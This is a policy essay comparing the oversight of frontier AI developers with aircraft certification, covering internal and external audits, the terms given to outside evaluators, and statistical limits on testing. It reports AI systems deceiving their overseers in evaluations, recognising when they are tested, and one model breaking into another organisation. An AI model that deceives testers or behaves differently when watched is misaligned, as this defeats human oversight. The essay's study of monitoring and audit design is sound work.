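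Black-box tests can show that a model will do something dangerous, but they are poor evidence that it won't, because the auditor may not have found the right request. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, for example, an auditor with only black-box access can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. An auditor who can retrain the model can remove the refusals, and if its answers are still useless, it probably lacks the knowledge.

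The MAX shows why documents matter as well. Timing pilots in a simulator would have been equivalent to a black-box test, but an outsider with Boeing's files could have quickly found the ten-second result.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system, with access to some non-public information. At the second, they look more widely at how the company runs itself, including the models it uses only internally. Audits at the highest level are continuous and designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which might suit a treaty between countries that distrust each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for every frontier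 developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

A scale like this would fix one of the accord's gaps. If a company had to state the level of its audit, a customer could tell a two-week look at one model from a six-month examination of the whole company. The stated level would also make clear what the auditors had assumed. TÜV's auditors told PIP when they were coming and trusted its account of its purchases, which is reasonable with an honest client but nearly useless with a dishonest one. The recommended levels are better suited to honest companies that have fooled themselves than to developers that set out to cheat, which they would not reliably catch. The record at Boeing and in OpenAI's tests suggests that self-deception is the more common problem.

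### Auditors on the company's own staff

Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, argued for the accord's second layer three years before the accord, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). An internal audit team is employed by the company but reports to its board, and it examines whether the company's risk management works. Schuett expected it to find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and give worried staff somewhere to take their concerns. It would also slow the company down, and senior managers could capture it.

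A December 2025 paper discusses the practical choices in designing such a team. Employees know the systems and can see secret material with little risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent and may have wider experience, but it takes longer to learn the systems, and sharing secrets with it makes a leak more likely. A company can combine the two. It also has to decide whether the team examines individual models, the wider systems around them or managers' decisions, and how often. A yearly audit makes sense for accounts, but a developer may release several models in a year.

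Many members of Boeing's unit felt pressure from managers who controlled their pay, and an AI developer's internal auditors could face the same problem. They can be better protected than the unit members were, because the board can set their pay and hear their complaints directly. But the unit members had a legal duty to the FAA, whereas an internal auditor who loses an argument with the board has no one else to appeal to.

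Internal audit is probably the easiest of the proposed improvements to make, because it requires no new law and gives no outsider access to secrets. It also improves external audits, because an auditor who visits for a few weeks can start from the problems the internal team has recorded.

### What existing evaluators see, and on what terms

A few organisations already test frontier models before release, and every one of them depends on the developer's consent.

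METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape human control. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users see only in summary, and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. This was more than METR had usually received. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said its other published reports did not have it.

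METR needed the company's private information to reach a useful conclusion, and the company would share it only if it could control what was published. Readers therefore have to trust that METR would have refused to publish a misleading report. That trust seems reasonable because METR has a good reputation and no fees to lose, but the same terms would be much more worrying for a firm that depended on repeat business.

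Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. In 2025 it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against using that version even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, reported that the final version behaved much better, and released it in May. To its credit, Anthropic published Apollo's advice, but Apollo could only advise, and Anthropic decided for itself whether it had fixed the problem.

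Time is often the tightest limit on outside auditors. Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model's output often mentioned that the model might be in a test, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed many more experiments to learn much.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has probably had the deepest access of the three. When it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it versions of the model without the usual refusals, private details of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for biological risks. It could also switch off some protections to examine others. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed many of the weaknesses. The institute can handle classified information, which most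 commercial auditors can't. But it is not a regulator, companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and it does not certify that a model is safe.

OpenAI described its general terms for outside testers in November 2025. It offers to pay them, though some decline, and the payment does not depend on the results. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they intend to publish for confidential material and factual accuracy. The terms are sensible, but they let OpenAI decide which testers to invite back.

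### Who chooses, who pays, who checks and who can stop a release

Four questions decide how far an outsider can trust any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers, as in SB 813 | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The attorney general | The developer, though the verifier can withdraw its certificate |
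| Internal audit | The developer's board or managers | The developer | The board | The board |
| METR | The developer and METR, by agreement | Mostly donors | Nobody formally | The developer |
| Apollo Research and commercial evaluators | The developer | The developer or donors | Nobody formally | The developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | British taxpayers | The British government | The developer |

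The table leaves out Brundage's assurance levels because they measure how thorough an audit is and could apply to almost any of these assessors.

The last column is nearly uniform because none of these proposals gives an outsider the power that the FAA has over a new aircraft. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the June 2026 order on federal testing doesn't either. Financial auditors can't close a company, as supporters of the accord could point out, but an accounting firm can refuse to sign, and a listed company without a signed audit soon has trouble with its lenders and its stock exchange. A frontier developer whose safety auditor refuses to sign can release the model the same day and may not have to disclose the refusal.

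Checks on the assessors are the easiest part of these arrangements to improve. The UK institute or its American counterpart could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as engineering colleges did in the Gujarat experiment, without examining every model. Developers would have to agree, since only the EU's AI Office can currently require them to allow such tests.

### Whether private auditors can be ready sooner

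The supporters' best argument is speed. An agency needs a law, a budget and staff, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors came three months after they signed the accord. Private firms can also pay enough to attract people who would otherwise work for a developer, whereas the government's Tech Force had hired very few people by June 2026. Auditors who start now will learn what works, and a later law can build on their methods.

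This is right about the near future. Outsiders who examine the models released in early 2027 will have to come from existing organisations, because there isn't time to create an American regulator first. A rough audit by a competent firm is better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a certificate of safety.

Over a slightly longer period the argument is weaker, because governments have sometimes moved quickly. In June 2023 Britain set up the team that became the AI Security Institute, and by May 2024 the team had published test results for five leading models. It paid technical staff well above normal civil service rates. Congress created the audit board in July 2002, and the board began inspecting the largest accounting firms the following year. The board is a non-profit that collects fees from listed companies, so it did not have to follow government pay scales. Both cases suggest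 that money and freedom to hire matter more than whether the employer is public or private.

There may also be too few qualified private auditors. METR, Apollo and similar groups have at most a few hundred technical staff between them, and the six signatories will all be looking for auditors in the same month. The big accounting and security firms have many more people, but most of them know how to test a company's controls and have never tried to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Desai thinks that assessing a whole AI system requires both kinds of expertise. She points to a new service from the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

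Deadlines can make the shortage worse. When the EU demanded better notified bodies before enough of them existed, manufacturers had to queue and politicians postponed the rules. The accord avoids a queue by accepting any auditor, so companies will find it easy to hire one by the 31 December deadline. A company that wants a careful audit may still have to wait for one of the few groups that can do it.

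## How AI differs from aircraft certification

Auditors of frontier AI developers in 2027 will be checking systems quite unlike aircraft. Most of the differences make relying on a company's own staff riskier than it was at Boeing, though a few make it safer.

### No agreed pass mark

The FAA allows a catastrophic failure of an airliner's flight controls no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States and finds that none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

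Aircraft engineers can work with such a number because they can measure how often a sensor or a pump breaks and combine the rates. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so testers have to try the whole thing, and this gets expensive quickly. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, the testers would need

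3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3 million trials without a single failure

and a service that answered a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. The trials also have to resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time, so a pass can depend on the phrasing the testers happened to choose.

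Levy and Perl propose that a government, rather than the developer, set the acceptable failure rate, and that testers then estimate the actual rate by random sampling. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. But random sampling measures accidental errors, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon will keep searching for wording that works, so the method suits a braking system much better than a frontier model.

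Aviation's own standards are also hard to apply to AI. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that for the most critical aircraft software, engineers must trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. They can't do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data. The FAA's existing methods would therefore probably not work on a frontier model, even if Congress gave the agency authority over such models. A European standards body hopes to finish the first aviation standard for AI in December 2026.

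AI has no numerical safety limit like the one used in aircraft certification, which makes it riskier to rely on company staff. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has no limit to point to, and neither does an official who doubts a favourable assessment. A limit would not be enough by itself, since Boeing had one and met it on paper by assuming that pilots react in four seconds.

### Nobody to delegate the work or take it back

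No American agency has the authority to license frontier models, so none can delegate that authority to developers or take it back. Developers assess their own models because no one else is assigned to do it.

Self-assessment by AI developers has one advantage over the FAA's system, which is that nobody should mistake a developer's safety report for a government certificate. European regulators, by contrast, accepted the MAX largely because of the FAA's work. The distinction became less clear in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both got "nods from the government" before releasing their newest models widely, although the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. An informal nod could reassure customers nearly as much as a certificate, without officials having to explain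 what they checked.

The closest AI equivalent to grounding an aircraft came on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic turned them off for every customer. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards. According to Axios, the government and the industry had not agreed on how serious such a flaw must be to cause alarm, and one person familiar with the dispute thought a common scale might have prevented the order.

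The government acted far faster than the FAA did in 2018, and without waiting for an accident. But it used export law, which governs who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands, when he lifted the order. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By contrast, when the FAA cleared the MAX, it published the changes Boeing had to make, and European regulators could examine them and ask for more.

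Relying on AI developers is riskier without a regulatory agency, mainly because officials have no mild penalty to use. The FAA could renew Boeing's authority for three years instead of five. A government that doesn't license AI developers can only try to persuade them or issue an emergency order, and it will probably tolerate a lot of poor work before it issues the order.

### Releases every few months

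Boeing spent about five years certifying the MAX, while a frontier developer may release several models in a single year. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the audit of a model before release "a moving target" for this reason. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, with a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. The developer's own staff have worked with the model since its training began, so outside evaluators have to rely on them for much of their information about it.

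Quick development also makes it easier to be honest about faults. A fault found late in an aircraft programme can mean years of extra work, so staff have a strong temptation to explain it away, whereas OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day. But competition adds pressure not to delay a release. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for only four months, a one-month delay uses up a quarter of that lead. Safety staff at an AI developer may therefore face about as much pressure as Boeing's did, with less time to resist it. On balance, the fast pace makes it riskier to rely on them, because a mistake is more likely to reach the public before an outsider finds it.

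### Products that change after the assessment

Boeing needs approval to change the flight software of an aircraft in service, but an AI developer can change a model, its standing instructions or its safety filters overnight. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that updated models during an outside evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or switched to weaker versions when their computers were busy without telling the evaluators.

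Mistakes in AI models are easier to correct because the models are easier to change than aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for every user at once, while the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. This is probably the best reason to trust AI developers with more self-assessment than Boeing. It doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

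A good assessment can go out of date without anyone noticing. Aviation's standard for the tools engineers use to check aircraft software has a rule for this. As Zietsman explains, a tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. After a change, the approval lapses unless the company justifies keeping it. If the tool's operating environment changes, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the company must work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest.

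The EU requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system changes substantially, though the provider usually decides what counts as substantial. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework, therefore overstates slightly when he says that no AI governance instrument imposes an equivalent burden.

### A model that gains tools before release

Suppose a developer decides to treat a model as dangerous if it can complete half of 40 hacking tasks. In March its testers give a new model one attempt at each task. It completes 12, or 30 percent, and they correctly record that it is below the threshold.

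In April the product team connects the model to a web browser and a program that runs code, and writes better instructions for it. Nobody retrains the model, so nobody thinks of it as a new one. Customers will also be able to try a task as often as they like, which matters even if the tools add nothing. Say that 15 of the 40 tasks are beyond the model and that it has an even chance at each of the other 25. One attempt at each gives about 12 successes, as in March. With five attempts at each, the expected number is

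25 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 24 of 40, or 60 percent

In May, the executives who approve the release see a table giving the figure as 30 percent. The testers accurately described the version they had, but the product team never knew that the result depended on a single attempt without tools. Boeing made the same kind of omission when it let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far without revising the safety assessment it had written for the weaker version.

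An outside auditor might also miss this, because the March records are accurate and an auditor hired to assess only the model would have no reason to test the finished product. Aviation's rule for changed tools would expose the problem, because the March result would lapse when the product team added the browser.

Something similar happened in practice with GPT-4. OpenAI's internal tests missed numerous capabilities that emerged after the model's release in 2023, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that compares AI with past industries. Some misses are unavoidable. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when a regulator certified it. But the tools in the earlier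 example existed before the release, and retesting would have taken the developer a few days.

### Harms that are hard to trace

People discover some AI harms almost as quickly as a plane crash. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in by OpenAI's models within days. But an email forged by a model, or a poison made with its advice, looks like the work of a person, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

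Crash investigators can recover the flight recorders, and in most countries they work for a body separate from the manufacturer. AI developers may have something comparable in their records of what users asked and how a model answered, but they keep those records themselves. The people best able to connect a harm to the product therefore work for the company that would have to pay for it, which makes relying on them riskier.

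*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU copy two features of aviation in its rules on AI incidents. Independent authorities would investigate incidents, and the law would separate reporting from liability, so that a company could admit a failure without the admission being used against it. The second feature has a drawback, because the threat of liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for near misses, which victims seldom notice and courts seldom hear about.

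### Models that can tell when they are being tested

An aircraft flies the same way whether or not an FAA pilot is on board, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, behaved differently in tests because engineers had programmed them to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is, and finds that frontier models often do recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier that read this activity would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

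The classifier's score shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. Its main conclusion is that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. Nobody yet knows how much evaluation awareness distorts test results for the most capable models. Developers have already lost some evidence because of it, as when Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

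Because of this problem, even an honest and fully independent tester can get the same misleading result as a developer's employee. But the developer's staff can examine the model's internal activity and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour among customers, whereas Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders rarely if ever get to see inside a model. For this problem, it is safer to rely on the developer's staff than on an auditor who can only send the model questions, provided that the staff examine this evidence and somebody outside the company learns what they find.

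### What comparisons with other industries have found

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments or private firms should evaluate advanced AI. It compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and scores each industry on factors such as how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how hard its claims are to verify and how secret the evidence is. Governments did more of the auditing themselves in high-scoring industries. The table gives some of the results, with staff numbers scaled to an AI industry earning $25 billion a year in the United States.

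| Industry | Average score (1 is low, 3 is high) | Government audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | No estimate | Hundreds, if the risk is high |

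Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should take a direct part in the most dangerous and secret tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could do the rest under supervision. They thought it acceptable for a company to choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, and neither is true of the most serious tests of frontier models.

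The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, so it is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. It classes aviation as an industry where the government is heavily involved at every stage, yet the FAA delegated most of the certification activities on the MAX. About 1,370 of the 1,800 aviation staff come from the FAA's Flight Standards branch, which mainly deals with airlines, pilots and mechanics, and only about 450 come from the branch that certifies aircraft. Scaling by revenue is also crude, as the researchers admit, because a developer that doubles its sales doesn't necessarily have twice as many models to test.

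Their estimate of hundreds of staff is still a useful rough guide. Axios gives CAISI's budget as $15 million and cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and $84 million for 280, with nothing left for computing time.

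Brundage and colleagues also studied the MAX and favored private auditors. They agree that a company should not certify itself, but they argue that governments can't match private salaries and that spreading the work among private firms makes politically motivated investigations less likely. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already cited the crashes as a reason to move oversight from the regulated company to independent private regulators, though it also treated the FAA's thin supervision as a warning for its own scheme. The disagreement with Stein and colleagues is largely about whether governments can hire qualified staff, and the example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that they can if they pay enough. The worry about politically motivated investigations is harder to answer after a summer in which officials negotiated releases company by company.

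Writers since 2025 have mostly accepted the comparison with aviation, with reservations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholars who borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and finance, and finds them fairly optimistic that AI rules can build on proven ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the harms are different in kind but that the reason for regulating is the same, to prevent irreversible damage. This seems right, but it doesn't settle who should certify AI systems. *Beyond Training* compares several older regimes with AI and finds that none offers a complete template.

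Stoica argues that AI policy should centre on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use, with some testing before release, rather than on certification before release. He reasons that governments punish people for what they do, not what they are capable of, and should treat AI the same way. He is executive chairman of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and might benefit from a shift to that kind of assessment.

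His point about open-ended uses is sound, as the hypothetical model above illustrates, but his analogy with people is weaker. Governments license pilots and surgeons before they start work, as he recognises, and a model can be copied a million times overnight, unlike a surgeon. Monitoring behaviour after release works well for frequent, small harms, but it would be a poor way to discover that a model can help someone start an epidemic. The name of his proposal, an AI Safety Management System, also comes from aviation, where such systems supplement certification rather than replace it.

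### Objections to using the MAX as a warning

Flying became extremely safe while delegation grew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA heavily, but it began by crediting the agency's certification process with a major role in a worldwide record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. On this view, the MAX was an exception and is therefore a poor guide for governments.

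Aviation's record does not show that delegated certification would be safe for AI, because aviation also had numerical limits, mandatory incident reports, independent investigators and an agency that could ground the fleet. Frontier AI developers in the United States would have delegation without most of these safeguards.

Another objection is that people study failures much more than successes. Nobody convenes ten aviation authorities to review an aircraft that has flown safely for 20 years, so the published record makes delegation look worse than it is. Later accounts can also exaggerate how much was delegated. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that Boeing certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts itself, but the inspector general put the share of delegated activities at 87 percent, and the Boeing employees who gave the approvals were acting for the FAA.

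People study the MAX because it failed, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often delegation fails. It can still show how a failure happens, because investigators with Boeing's internal records could trace the warnings about MCAS from person to person, which a survey of safe aircraft would not allow. Some other evidence, such as the Gujarat experiment, doesn't come from cases chosen for their failures.

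Direct government review can also miss faults, as it did with the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines MAX and the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The government's AI tests may have a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which have the expertise and don't depend on developers for money.

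Government reviewers can be useful without being better than the company's staff, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose a developer's testers miss 10 percent of serious faults and a government team misses 30 percent. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, only 3 percent of the faults get past both. If the government team starts from the developer's assumptions, it may miss every fault that the developer missed, so 10 percent still get past both. Boeing and the FAA shared an assumption of this kind, that pilots would react within four seconds.
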